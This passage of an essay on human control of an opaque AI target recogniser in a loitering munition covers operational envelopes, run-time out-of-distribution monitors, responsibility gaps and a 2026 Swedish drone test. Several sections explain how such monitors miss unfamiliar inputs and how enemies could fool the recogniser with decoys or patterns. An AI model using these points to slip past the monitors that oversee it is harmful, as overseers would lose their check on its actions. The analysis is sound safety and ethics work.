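Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, makes the general case for this approach. In robotics, the envelope is the space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi widened the idea to explain why some simple machines succeed. A dishwasher works well because engineers built a closed box around it that suits its limited abilities. A humanoid robot at the sink would keep encountering things it could not handle, and might misidentify a tablet computer as a plate and scrub it.

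Robbins takes the idea of the envelope, which Floridi used to explain what makes machines effective, and turns it into a test of whether people may use them at all. On this view, an opaque program can be acceptable if people know five other things about it.

| What people must know | What this means | For the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the program learned from | Which vehicles, in what light, weather and terrain |
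| Inputs | The combined data from all its sensors | Infrared images of whatever is on the farmland |
| Function | What the machine is for | Destroying tanks |
| Outputs | Everything it is able to do | Circling, diving, detonating |
| Boundaries | The situations it can encounter | This square of farmland for half an hour |

These kinds of knowledge can partly make up for one another. If every possible output is harmless, the inputs hardly matter. Robbins points out that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could receive live video from cameras all over the world and would still only output a legal move. A machine that fires bullets might also be acceptable if it fires only on a user's command and inside a bulletproof room. The munition's output is an explosion over open country, so people have to restrict its inputs instead.

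Robbins also shows that people can weigh the outcomes of using a program without knowing how it decides. Cortis monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and nobody can explain any of its alarms. A false alarm sends an ambulance on a wasted journey, while a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than if the program did not exist.

The same exercise is less reassuring for the munition. A missed tank leaves the army roughly where it would have been without the launch, but a false alarm kills a farmer who would otherwise have lived. Only trials can show how often each outcome will occur. Robbins accepts that a machine with a good envelope can still do its job badly, or do a job that nobody should give to a machine.

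Robbins concludes that using a machine is unethical if people cannot build an envelope for it. They may know too little about the machine to say where the boundary should run, or they may know where it should run but find it too expensive to enforce. Robbins's main example of the second problem, in 2019, was the driverless car.

### What a system can do and what it ought to do

Car makers already write a kind of envelope called an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as certain roads, weather and kinds of traffic. Outside it, a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think this is incomplete because it describes what a system can do but not what it ought to do. They therefore propose a "moral operational design domain", which adds moral limits to the technical ones. For instance, the munition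 may be able to recognise a tank parked beside a hospital but still ought not to attack it.

They ask that somebody define the domain explicitly and that the system contain something that keeps it within that domain. For physical limits, they suggest borrowing from aviation. Geofencing stops an aircraft from crossing a line on a map, and flight envelope protection blocks any pilot command that would take it beyond its operating limits. Both rely on quantities that instruments can measure, such as position and speed.

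Moral limits are harder to build in. Engineers could try to guarantee that bad outcomes stay below a certain probability, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that such guarantees may not hold in the real world. People also disagree about morality, and much of it is hard to measure, so the domain's limits will stay unclear. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that humans must judge when a system should leave its domain, and when nobody should use it at all.

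They also want people to be able to bring a system back if it strays. Nobody can do that with the munition once it is in the air, so people have to make all of these judgements before launch. If the munition leaves its domain, all it can do is refrain from attacking, whereas a car can hand over to a driver.

### Control by setting the terms in advance

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that control before launch is enough. Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that meaningful human control requires people only in the policy loop.

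People can control an autonomous weapon in several ways. Its hardware limits what it can do, so a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Deployers choose the place and time, and can set a timer that switches the weapon off after an hour. They also choose the targeting parameters, such as the confidence threshold, a list of markings that the weapon must never attack, or a rule that several sensors must agree. Each of these choices rules out some things the weapon might otherwise do and brings the rest closer to what the commander intended. Few people would say that a grenade is out of control just because the soldier who throws it doesn't control where each fragment goes.

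Wood's most useful example is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and vibration, so it may mistake a bulldozer or a heavy farm machine for a tank. A responsible deployer keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be driving their vehicles but enemy tanks are still deployed.

Wood attaches conditions to the argument: the people involved must act in good faith, the weapon must not go on learning in the field, and its users must know its limitations well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. The last condition nearly repeats half (a). It is easy to meet in the bulldozer case, because the mistake follows from what the sensors measure. But nothing about a bus at dusk would lead anyone to expect recogniser B to take it for a tank, so a commander has a reason to draw the boundary away from bus routes only after learning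 of this failure mode.

Wood answers that unpredictability is a different fault from lack of control. Someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. Similarly, launching an unpredictable weapon may break the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, even though the person who launched it was in control. This might well settle who is to blame for the farmer's death, but it is less helpful to an officer who wants to prevent such a death and has to decide where the munition may fly.

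### An envelope for the munition

The Geneva draft mentions limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks. The munition also needs limits on weather, which affects its error rate, and on civilian presence, which affects how many people are at risk. Suppose the testers and the commander's staff agree on the following limits for one launch.

| Limit | For this launch | What can check it in flight |
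|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tanks only | The network itself |
| Area | A square 2.5 kilometres across | Satellite navigation and a stored map |
| Time | Fifteen minutes | A clock |
| Weather and ground | Rain on ploughed land, 5 to 15°C | A thermometer for the temperature; software that judges the images for the rest |
| Number of attacks | One | The single warhead |
| Civilian presence | At most five vehicles, all tractors | Only software that recognises and counts vehicles |

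The clock, the map and the warhead do not depend on anyone's understanding of the network. They can still fail, for instance if an enemy jams satellite navigation. But engineers understand that failure, and can program the munition to abandon the attack if it loses track of its position.

These limits can greatly reduce the risk to civilians without making the recogniser more accurate, because it encounters fewer vehicles that it could mistake for a target. The original order covered a square five kilometres across for half an hour, during which forty civilian vehicles would pass. If the smaller square and shorter time reduce that to five, and the false alarm rate is 2 per cent, the chance of diving on a civilian vehicle falls from 55 per cent to about 10 per cent. As before, this assumes that no tank appears first and that errors are independent.

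Because it has only one warhead, the munition can't repeat a mistake, though it is no less likely to make one. That protection disappears if the commander launches ten munitions together, because they all carry the same network and may all mistake the same kind of vehicle. A limit on the number of attacks therefore has to cover the whole group.

Confining the munition to a map square does not keep people out of the square, and refugees could drive into it five minutes after launch. The commander learns about civilian traffic from patrols, reconnaissance drones and local residents, but this information starts to go out of date as soon as they report it. A short time limit is the best available protection because it leaves less time for the situation to change.

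"Tanks only" is the weakest limit in the table, though it looks like the strictest. It relies on the network to recognise tanks, and the network may get that wrong, so the limit holds only as often as the network is right.

The limit on weather and ground covers only the conditions that somebody thought to write down. If the network also responds to how recently the farmer ploughed, and nobody realised this, a commander could obey every written limit and still launch the munition in conditions where testers have not shown it to work, which the limits were supposed to prevent.

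Limits can also conflict with each other. Launching at night suits Wood's anti-tank weapon, because radar and vibration sensors work much the same in the dark. But the munition has an infrared camera, and the ground and the vehicles on it cool after sunset. If the trials took place by day, nobody knows the false alarm rate at night, when farmers are safest. The army would have to pay for night trials before following Wood's advice.

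### Software that notices unfamiliar images

Clocks and thermometers cannot detect a new kind of object in the scene, such as a combine harvester. To catch changes like this, engineers can add a run-time monitor, a program that checks each input while the system is operating and blocks the action if the input looks too unlike the training data. This is called abstaining, and in this case it means the munition keeps circling.

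The confidence score makes a poor monitor, because it was 0.94 both for the familiar tank (raw scores of 5, 2 and 1) and for the unfamiliar harvester (1, −2 and −3). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the overall size of the raw scores, which the confidence formula discards. Their method raises *e* to the power of each score, adds up the results and takes the natural logarithm:

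ln(*e*⁵ + *e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 5.07 for the tank

ln(*e*¹ + *e*⁻² + *e*⁻³) ≈ 1.07 for the harvester

If the munition needed a value of at least 3 before it could dive, it would spare the harvester.

Researchers usually compare monitors by setting each to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, then counting how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. Liu and colleagues did this with a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A monitor based on the confidence score wrongly accepted 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images, and one based on the formula above accepted 33 per cent. When they used a large collection of other pictures to teach the network what unfamiliar images look like, the share fell to about 3 per cent.

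That is a large improvement, but the test was fairly easy. The unfamiliar pictures showed things like textures, house numbers and rooms, which look nothing like a frog or a lorry, whereas a harvester in a field looks much more like a tank.

How much would a monitor help the munition? Suppose the false alarm rate is 2 per cent inside the envelope and 30 per cent outside it, and that 5 per cent of encounters with civilian vehicles happen outside. Without a monitor, the overall rate is

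95% × 2% + 5% × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%

Now add a monitor that catches 80 per cent of the exits, meaning the encounters outside the envelope. Only a fifth of them can still lead to a dive, so the rate becomes

95% × 2% + 5% × 20% × 30% = 1.9% + 0.3% = 2.2%

The monitor removes most of the extra danger. Detecting unfamiliar conditions cannot bring the error rate below 1.9 per cent, because the remaining errors happen in familiar ones. The monitor also makes the recogniser less effective militarily. If it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of familiar images, a recogniser that used to find 95 per cent of tanks will act on only about 90 per cent.

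### Can a network learn to recognise what it has never seen?

There are theoretical reasons to doubt that monitors can be made reliable in general. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that in several settings, no program trained only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data, however many examples it is given.

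One obstacle is that a harvester and a tank may produce exactly the same blurred image from a kilometre away. A monitor that rejects this image loses some real tanks, and one that accepts it lets some harvesters through. The better choice depends on how common harvesters are in the area, and adding more training images of tanks, tractors and lorries doesn't provide that information.

Fang and colleagues also found that detection can be learnable under narrower assumptions, some of which are realistic. It helps if familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap and the network is flexible enough to separate them. The theorems therefore leave open whether a monitor for the munition can work, but anyone who vouches for one has to say which unfamiliar things it is supposed to catch and why it should be able to distinguish them from familiar ones.

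### Who understands the monitor?

A learned monitor is another opaque network, or another use of the same one, so somebody has to understand when the monitor itself fails. Robbins considers a similar difficulty with driverless cars, which contain many programs that use one another's outputs. Passengers and the public should judge the car as a whole, but the manufacturer is the user of each component and has to know the inputs, outputs, function and boundaries of every one. By that standard, the monitor needs its own envelope.

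The 80 per cent catch rate does not show which exits the monitor misses. It may miss a random fifth of exits of every kind. In that case, if a launch takes place entirely outside the envelope and three civilian vehicles pass, the monitor cuts the chance of a wrong dive from 66 per cent to about 17 per cent. Or, if mud accounts for a fifth of exits, the monitor may detect every exit caused by snow or fog and none caused by mud. On a muddy day the chance is then still 66 per cent, although the monitor has led the commander to think it is lower.

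The exits that the monitor misses may also be the most dangerous. A harvester that produces high raw scores for "tank" will get past a monitor based on those scores, and is also the kind that the munition is most likely to attack. Suppose the false alarm rate is 20 per cent in the exits that the monitor catches and 70 per cent in those that it misses. The average over all exits is still 30 per cent, but the overall rate with the monitor is 2.6 per cent instead of 2.2.

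Testers can measure the catch rate by showing the monitor snow, fog and harvesters. But once they have thought of a condition, they can also test the recogniser in it or write it into the envelope. The monitor is most valuable in conditions that nobody thought of, where testers can't measure its catch rate.

This regress can stop at any check that people understand. Engineers could write a cruder monitor by hand, for instance one that compares the ground temperature in each image with the range in the training images. It would miss the harvester, but everybody would know that it misses harvesters, and the commander could look for them by other means.

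People can also use a monitor before launch, while someone can still act on its warning. If a reconnaissance drone photographs the farmland an hour before launch and the monitor rejects half the pictures, the commander can call off the attack without knowing what is wrong. If the monitor accepts all the pictures, that is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### A drone on a Swedish test range

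In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and struck it with explosives. The arms company BAE Systems built the drone, called ALMA, and the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the recogniser. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), people defined the mission, set the parameters and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by with a working connection throughout and did not intervene. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds in its headline that the drone relied on "a human-drawn map".

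This is the division of labour that Wood describes. People decided where the drone could look and what it was for, and the software decided which object to hit. The test shows that a small aircraft can do its part without help, but it is very weak evidence about errors. If it counts as one trial without a mistake, the calculation used for the tractors shows only that the error rate is probably below 95 per cent. The test also took place on a range, where the organisers presumably knew about every object the drone could find.

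Scaleout's plans to update its models rapidly raise a harder problem for envelopes. Haidamashko (2026), in *Штучний інтелект для дронів дозволяє автономно атакувати цілі*, reports that a model trained in the desert can be adapted to a city within a day using new sensor data, and that the software can go on training during a mission. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, sees this rapid updating as a lasting advantage. Retraining may well reduce errors in the new surroundings, but testers establish an envelope for one fixed version of a network. Each update gives them a new version to test, with perhaps a day to run 149 trials for every condition, and Wood's argument does not cover a model that keeps learning in flight.

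### Driverless cars and a closed road

Waymo runs driverless taxis within mapped service areas, so it has far more experience than any army of running a system within strict limits on its use. The company has published analyses in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's cars share ordinary streets with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, although Robbins argued in 2019 that a properly enveloped driverless car would need roads without them, and road signs that transmit signals. The cars' record suggests that an envelope can be good enough without excluding every surprise, provided somebody has measured how the system handles the usual kinds of surprise.

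But suppose road workers close a lane inside the service area, and a car drives past the barrier. The car is still within its service area, but the road no longer matches the map. The munition would be in the same position if refugees drove into its square. And no one can predict from a very good average over many millions of miles what a car will do at one particular barrier.

Waymo also has advantages that an army lacks. It gathers its record on the kind of streets where its cars will drive next, whereas the army's trials take place before the war. If a car went wrong at the barrier, passengers and police would see it, and the company could keep its cars off such roads while it looked for the cause. If the munition destroys a tractor behind enemy lines, the army may never learn of the mistake, and may launch another munition of the same type the next day.

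### Enemies and impatient commanders

Unlike road workers, who confuse driverless cars by accident, an enemy will try to confuse the munition. An enemy that learns the limits of the munition's envelope will use them. If the munition may not fly in fog, the enemy can move its tanks then. It can also cover them in strange patterns so that the monitor abstains. These tricks let targets escape, but they do not endanger the farmer.

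The danger comes from changes that the monitor does not notice. An enemy could put decoy tanks beside a road full of refugees, or find a pattern that makes lorries look like tanks to the network. An envelope based on weather and terrain gives no protection against this, because the enemy has changed neither. The limits on time and area still hold, because these tricks cannot make the munition fly for more than fifteen minutes or attack a village outside the permitted square.

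Tricks that only make the munition abstain can still do harm by making commanders impatient. If it keeps returning no result, somebody will want to lower the monitor's threshold. Wood suggests that a deployer may sensibly switch off the vibration sensors on soft ground, where tanks produce few vibrations. But a commander under fire could use the same switch to remove a safeguard out of impatience.

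Even a commander acting in good faith, as Wood assumes, can widen the envelope by small steps. The trials covered ploughed land in rain. Stubble in rain seems close enough, then stubble in drizzle, then stubble in drizzle at dusk. Each step looks reasonable compared with the last, but the munition ends up being used in conditions that no tester would have approved.

The manufacturer could lock the limits so that only the people who ran the trials can change them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend recording every human decision that affects a system's behaviour, so that investigators can later trace what it did to the people who made those decisions. A log of changes to the limits would at least make each widening somebody's deliberate act, and a commander would find it much harder to say afterwards that the munition had simply malfunctioned. But an army that is losing can overrule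 its testers, and a log cannot prevent the munition from attacking.

### Does a narrow envelope leave the network anything to do?

If the limits confine a recogniser to land that is empty except for tanks, an army may not need a neural network. A sensor that reacts to anything heavy and loud would find the tanks, and officers could predict its mistakes. Armies want recognisers for places where tanks and tractors mix, which is where such limits are hardest to set.

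An intermediate case is a strip of land along the front that its residents have left. It contains tanks, but also wrecks, burnt-out lorries and the enemy's decoys. A neural network could still be useful there, because it might waste fewer warheads on wrecks than a simpler sensor would. Suppose the commander's staff have good evidence that the chance of any civilian vehicle, including an ambulance, entering the strip during the munition's flight is at most 2 per cent. Then the chance of the munition attacking a civilian vehicle is also at most 2 per cent, even if the network mistakes every such vehicle for a tank.

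The commander can work out this limit entirely from knowledge about people and roads, which officers know how to gather and can check. This doesn't require the false alarm rate, a monitor, or any account of what the network responds to. A commander who knows enough about the people and roads understands the possible effects on civilian traffic well enough to answer for them, even though the recogniser is still opaque.

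For the farmland, where tractors cross all afternoon, the same reasoning gives a limit close to 100 per cent. The commander has to rely on the network not to target the tractors, and on the testers to have tried it in every condition that affects whether it does.

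## Who has to understand, and can experience stand in for technical knowledge?

The testers know how often the recogniser mistakes a tractor for a tank, and the commander knows how many tractors will cross the farmland. The tracing condition requires a single person both to understand the weapon and to know that others may blame them for what it does, so it is not met if the testers and the commander each have only part of that understanding.

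Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the danger with a case in which nobody means harm. The programmers know the weapon's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate it. If it then kills a farmer, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap, because nobody both understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for its use.

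Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition counts anyone who was "in a position to understand", but in discussing the case they apply a stricter test and look for somebody who is actually aware that others will hold them to account. A programmer who knows the limits, and could have worked out that people would blame them for keeping quiet, seems to meet the condition as worded, even without that awareness. The wording may be enough for assigning blame afterwards, but the stricter test is better suited to preventing harm, because a programmer who never thinks of the weapon's use as their concern will not warn anybody.

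One could close the gap by making programmers feel responsible or by training commanders. For the munition, training the commander looks more useful, because even a conscientious programmer wouldn't know who drives across the farmland.

### How much would one person have to know?

Dan Saxon's list of what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon gives some idea of how much there is to understand. The list appears again below, with the people who could supply each answer for the munition.

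| What the general must consider | Who could answer |
|---|---|
| Range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be there | Manufacturer and testers; the commander's staff for the civilians |
| Whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place | Testers, staff and a lawyer together |
| Whether the mission calls for closer human supervision | The commander |
| Whether anyone could switch it off at once | The manufacturer (for this munition, nobody could) |
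| Whether an enemy could tamper with the software | Security engineers |
| How well trained the operators are | The commander and the instructors |

The commander can answer only about two of the six from their own knowledge. Saxon expected such weapons to strain a general's "already taxed mental capacity". The second half of the condition may also fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who rely on computers for decisions can come to feel less responsible for the consequences.

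Designers can lighten the burden by fulfilling their duty to let users check a system beforehand. The munition's manufacturer would presumably have to give the army the test results for each kind of vehicle, light and weather; a list of the vehicles in the training images; and a copy of the recogniser to run on the army's own pictures. It would also have to announce every retraining. A manufacturer that kept its test results secret, or sold the munition on terms that barred the army from testing it, would fail this duty even if the recogniser were very accurate.

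### Can people share out the understanding?

Wood and Rebera think virtually no user of an opaque system will be an expert in both the technology and their own field. Armies therefore divide the knowledge among many people, as they already divide control. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes Merel Ekelhof's argument that military control is spread along a chain of decisions and does not require a direct link to the weapon. Calvert also finds it odd that one framework for autonomous weapons considers only the operator, when many other people influence what the weapon does.

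But people in the same army do not automatically combine what they know. Recogniser B from the earlier example mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, including half of all buses at dusk. Suppose a tester knows about the buses, an intelligence officer knows that two buses will bring farm workers home this evening, and the commander knows that the launch is at dusk. If the commander is told only the 1 per cent error rate and that two vehicles are expected, he or she would estimate the chance of a wrong attack as 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. Anyone who knew all three facts would get 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent (assuming again that errors are independent and no tank appears first).

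Between them, the team members know enough to save the passengers, but none of them knows the passengers are in danger. The commander is to blame for not asking the tester about buses, unless secrecy rules kept the results inside the company, in which case blame shifts towards whoever made the rules.

The usual remedy is for one person to gather the necessary knowledge from experts. A commander can do this without becoming an engineer, just as a pilot relies on mechanics. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) models the arrangement on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. A commander would set out in advance what an autonomous weapon may do, after working through possible outcomes and their likelihoods with experts and in simulations. The simulations could slow down events too fast for people to follow and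 speed up those too slow to hold their attention.

In medicine, a patient's directive carries more legal weight after good, sustained conversations with doctors than after a single chat, and misleading or insufficient information can undermine it. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders, arguing that one who is given only some of the facts, to suit somebody else's agenda, is not free enough to be morally responsible for the decision. By that standard, a tester who knew about the buses but deliberately reported only the 1 per cent would take on much of the commander's responsibility.

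Devitt admits that advance care directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody discussed. A commander's plan has the same weakness, because experts can brief a commander only on the situations they have thought of.

For the middle reading of half (a), the experts would have to pass on at least three things:

- the known failure modes, with rates, such as "half of all buses at dusk";
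- the tested conditions, with the number of independent vehicles in each and the version of the network;
- the remaining uncertainty, including the highest error rate that the trials leave open and the conditions that nobody tried.

Uncertainty is the easiest information to lose between the tester and the commander. A tester writes that the recogniser made no mistakes with 149 tractors, so its false alarm rate is probably below 2 per cent. In a summary, this becomes "98 per cent reliable", and in the briefing, "works on tractors". The shorter versions are easier to remember, but the commander needs the first one to calculate the risk from forty tractors. The commander must also pass information back to the testers, who may see no reason to bring up the evening buses unless the commander mentions them.

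Such testimony can satisfy the middle reading, because the commander only has to know when and how often the recogniser fails. It works less well for the strong reading. A commander can repeat that the network relies on the grass around a vehicle, but if someone asks what it would do on gravel, the commander has to go back to the specialists.

### Scoring the chain

Researchers on driverless cars have tried to measure how well a whole group of people satisfies the tracing condition. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called the evaluation cascade. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as follows:

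1. Assessors consider four aspects in order: operational control of the car, human involvement, someone's ability to understand and use the system, and someone's ability to understand their own moral responsibility for it.
2. They score every person involved on each aspect, on a six-point scale with 5 at the top.
3. For each aspect, they keep the highest score that anyone achieved.
4. They work down the list, and whenever an aspect scores higher than the running result, they keep the lower number.

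In one example, either a person or the software could drive the car. The running results were 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a final score of 2 out of 5. Good control of the steering could not make up for the fact that nobody understood the system well. A campaign to make drivers feel more responsible would not have raised the score by itself, because the score for understanding already limited the result to 2.

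The weakest aspect, not the weakest person, therefore determines the result, which causes a problem. Suppose the programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case get these scores, and the first two aspects score 5.

| | Programmer | Commander | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the system | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Understands own responsibility | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 |

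The cascade takes the highest score in each of the first two rows, which gives 5 out of 5 for a case meant to illustrate a responsibility gap. Assessors could avoid this by taking the lower of each person's two scores and then the highest of those, which gives 1. This would keep the requirement that one person meet both halves.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, asked five experts what they thought of the cascade. Most found it valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing, though all five had published on meaningful human control and may have been inclined to favour such tools. They advised looking at every score, because using only the final one discards information. They also opposed a pass mark, because the scores are subjective and control is a matter of degree.

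Without a pass mark, an army can still use the scores to compare two munitions or to find out where training is most needed. But somebody eventually has to approve or reject a munition, and the scores are not enough to decide that.

One of the experts suggested checking understanding more objectively by asking an operator to predict what the robot will do in a particular situation, then running it to see if they were right. Another study of drivers, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), combines measurements of their behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. This can reveal people who feel in control when they aren't, like the overconfident commanders.

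### Getting to know a machine

People often learn to use a machine well by working with it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues count both practical skill and theoretical knowledge towards control, so an officer with long experience might need less theory. They also report a discussion among 11 Dutch driving examiners, some of whom thought drivers should learn to use automated features through experience. This raised the awkward question of who is responsible for the car while the driver is still learning.

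Wood (2026) develops the idea furthest in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, comparing opaque systems to army dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, and dogs sometimes disobey, but armies trust them because their handlers know them. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about animal behaviour. A tank commander can sense that something is wrong with the vehicle before they can say what. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency, and that people should think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems rather than users.

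A handler in this sense would take part in the system's training, see its data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it. They would decide in the field whether using it was lawful, and afterwards help technicians find out what had gone wrong. Wood argues that an army can't buy a finished AI system and expect to use it responsibly, just as it can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger. The handler also answers for the outcome, because a central part of the job is allowing for the dog's mistakes before taking off the muzzle.

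A handler who had spent months trying to fool the munition's recogniser would probably know more about how it fails than a commander who had read a two-page summary. But much of this would be technical knowledge, learned first-hand. Wood acknowledges that trust based on familiarity may not make people good at predicting, that pet owners often predict their animals' behaviour imperfectly, and that handlers need at least some technical knowledge.

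The comparison depends on feedback. A dog handler sees the animal's behaviour every day and notices at once when it goes wrong. Recogniser B rarely makes mistakes. A handler who watched it label forty typical civilian vehicles in an exercise would have a 67 per cent chance of seeing none, and might come to trust a recogniser that attacks buses at dusk.

A handler would learn even less from real launches. The munition destroys itself along with whatever it hits, often where nobody can go and look, so the handler may count a destroyed tractor as a success. A dog comes home, and it may show signs of fear or confusion that a good handler can read in time to call it back, but the munition gives no such signs after launch.

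Laboratory work can fill part of the gap. A handler could watch the recogniser label 5,000 stored images in under three hours, at two seconds each. With the same mix of vehicles as in the original test, there would be about 50 false alarms, and the handler would notice that they were all buses at dusk. The munition has an advantage over dogs here, because every copy carries the same network, so what one handler learns applies to all of them. However, a retrained network may behave differently even if it keeps the same name, so handlers would need to learn its behaviour again.

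Stored images cover only conditions that somebody has photographed, and a table of test results would reveal the trouble with buses faster than three hours of watching. To substitute for technical knowledge, familiarity has to give handlers something the table doesn't, perhaps reliable hunches about vehicles and weather that nobody has tested. The studies described earlier found that people are poor at guessing where models fail, but Vafa and colleagues asked people to judge a model from its answer to one other question, which is weak evidence about people with months of practice. An army could test this by asking experienced handlers, and officers who had only read the test report, to predict the recogniser's mistakes on new images. If the handlers did no better than the officers, their hunches would not justify a launch.

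Wood also notes that the comparison partly fails, because one dog's mistake usually has to do with that dog and that moment, whereas an AI system's mistake may reveal a fault that many weapons share. Soldiers can also become too fond of machines. One soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot. A handler attached to a recogniser may be reluctant to accept that it confuses buses with tanks.

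### Can good judgement fill the gap?

Wood and Rebera trust the commander's character and practical judgement, meaning the ability to see what matters in a situation without following a rule. They think that, by default, commanders should not deploy an opaque system. But they treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. Suppose an enemy is massing its forces, and a commander can cope for now but could not if a second front opened. If simpler systems and colleagues can't take over enough of the work, the commander may hand some of it, such as shooting down incoming missiles, to an opaque system.

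Even then, the less a commander understands the system, the more tightly its use should be limited. Someone without even a minimal understanding should not use it, and a superior who doubts a subordinate's judgement should take the decision away from them.

This is sensible advice, but judgement does not replace knowledge of the recogniser. A wise commander may notice that the briefing did not cover dusk, that the contractor seems too eager, or that they themselves are too tired to decide. These are all good reasons to refuse or to ask more questions, but none of them shows how often the recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank. Practical judgement is most useful for meeting the second half of the tracing condition and for recognising that the first half is unmet.

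Treating judgement as a resource also leads Wood and Rebera to the odd conclusion that commanders who have delegated a task should end the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise they delegated too soon. In a war, we would want them to keep some in reserve for surprises, such as a report that the munition has hit a bus.

### Launching a weapon that nobody understands well

In the cases so far, somebody knew something important about the recogniser or could have found it out. Now suppose nobody does, and everybody is aware of this. The testers had time to try only ten tractors on farmland like this. The recogniser made no mistakes, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The manufacturer cannot say what the network responds to. The minister, the general and the commander have all read the report. As enemy tanks approach, the commander launches the munition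 while three tractors are in the area, and it kills a farmer.

On one view there is no responsibility gap, because the commander is responsible for choosing to launch despite knowing that the risk was large and poorly understood. The commander therefore can't blame the network for the result. Wood would add that someone who takes the muzzle off a dog is responsible if it bites. Wood and Rebera call the use of opaque systems potentially negligent when users can foresee that unpredictable behaviour may be dangerous. "Reckless" seems the better word for this commander, who took the risk knowingly rather than overlooking it.

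Other philosophers doubt that AI creates responsibility gaps at all. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that Simpson and Müller, and Tigard, have argued against the existence, importance or novelty of such gaps. Wood and Rebera cite a reply by Kiener titled *AI and responsibility: No gap, but abundance*. Abundance fits this example rather well, because the minister, the general and the commander could all have stopped the launch.

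Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea of the responsibility gap in 2004, took the opposite view. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise his argument, it is fair to blame someone for a bad outcome only if they could to some extent predict and control it, and machine learning makes both difficult. Robert Sparrow had the same worry about weapons that learn. Mittelstadt and colleagues extended it to opaque systems, including networks that no longer learn, such as the munition's. On this view, punishing the commander for the farmer's death would be scapegoating, because nobody controlled what happened.

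The two sides are partly talking about different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, and the launch does not close all of them.

| Kind of gap | After the reckless launch |
|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody is fairly to blame | Closed, if taking the risk was wrong |
| Moral accountability: nobody can explain to others what the system did | Open: nobody can tell the family why it chose the tractor |
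| Public accountability: no official can explain it to a court or parliament | Partly open: officials can explain the decision, but not the mistake |
| Active responsibility: people are unable to meet their obligations | Open: nobody knew how to use the munition without endangering farmers |

Recklessness therefore provides someone to blame, but not the control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted from tracing. Their commander who knowingly makes an unlawful attack satisfies the tracing condition, but that commander knows what the weapon will do, whereas the commander on the farmland knows only that nobody can say what it will do.

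The "if" in the table's first row matters because taking a known risk is reckless only when the risk is unjustified. The commander might say that the tanks were about to overrun a village. An officer firing an artillery shell can support such a claim by weighing the likely harm to civilians against the people the strike would save. But after ten trials of the munition, the chance of it attacking one of the three tractors could be anywhere from close to zero to 59 per cent. The commander can't show that the risk was worth taking without some idea of how large it was. So using a recogniser that nobody understands will usually be hard to defend, except where the risk is low whatever the network does, such as in the abandoned strip along the front.

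It would also be unfair to blame only the commander, who may have had no other weapon and a direct order to fire. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish for people who take the blame for a complex system they had little control over. If the commander was in that position, responsibility goes back to whoever sent the munition to the front after ten trials. That person could not have predicted what the network would do either, but they could have ordered another 139 trials or allowed the munition to fly only where there were no tractors.
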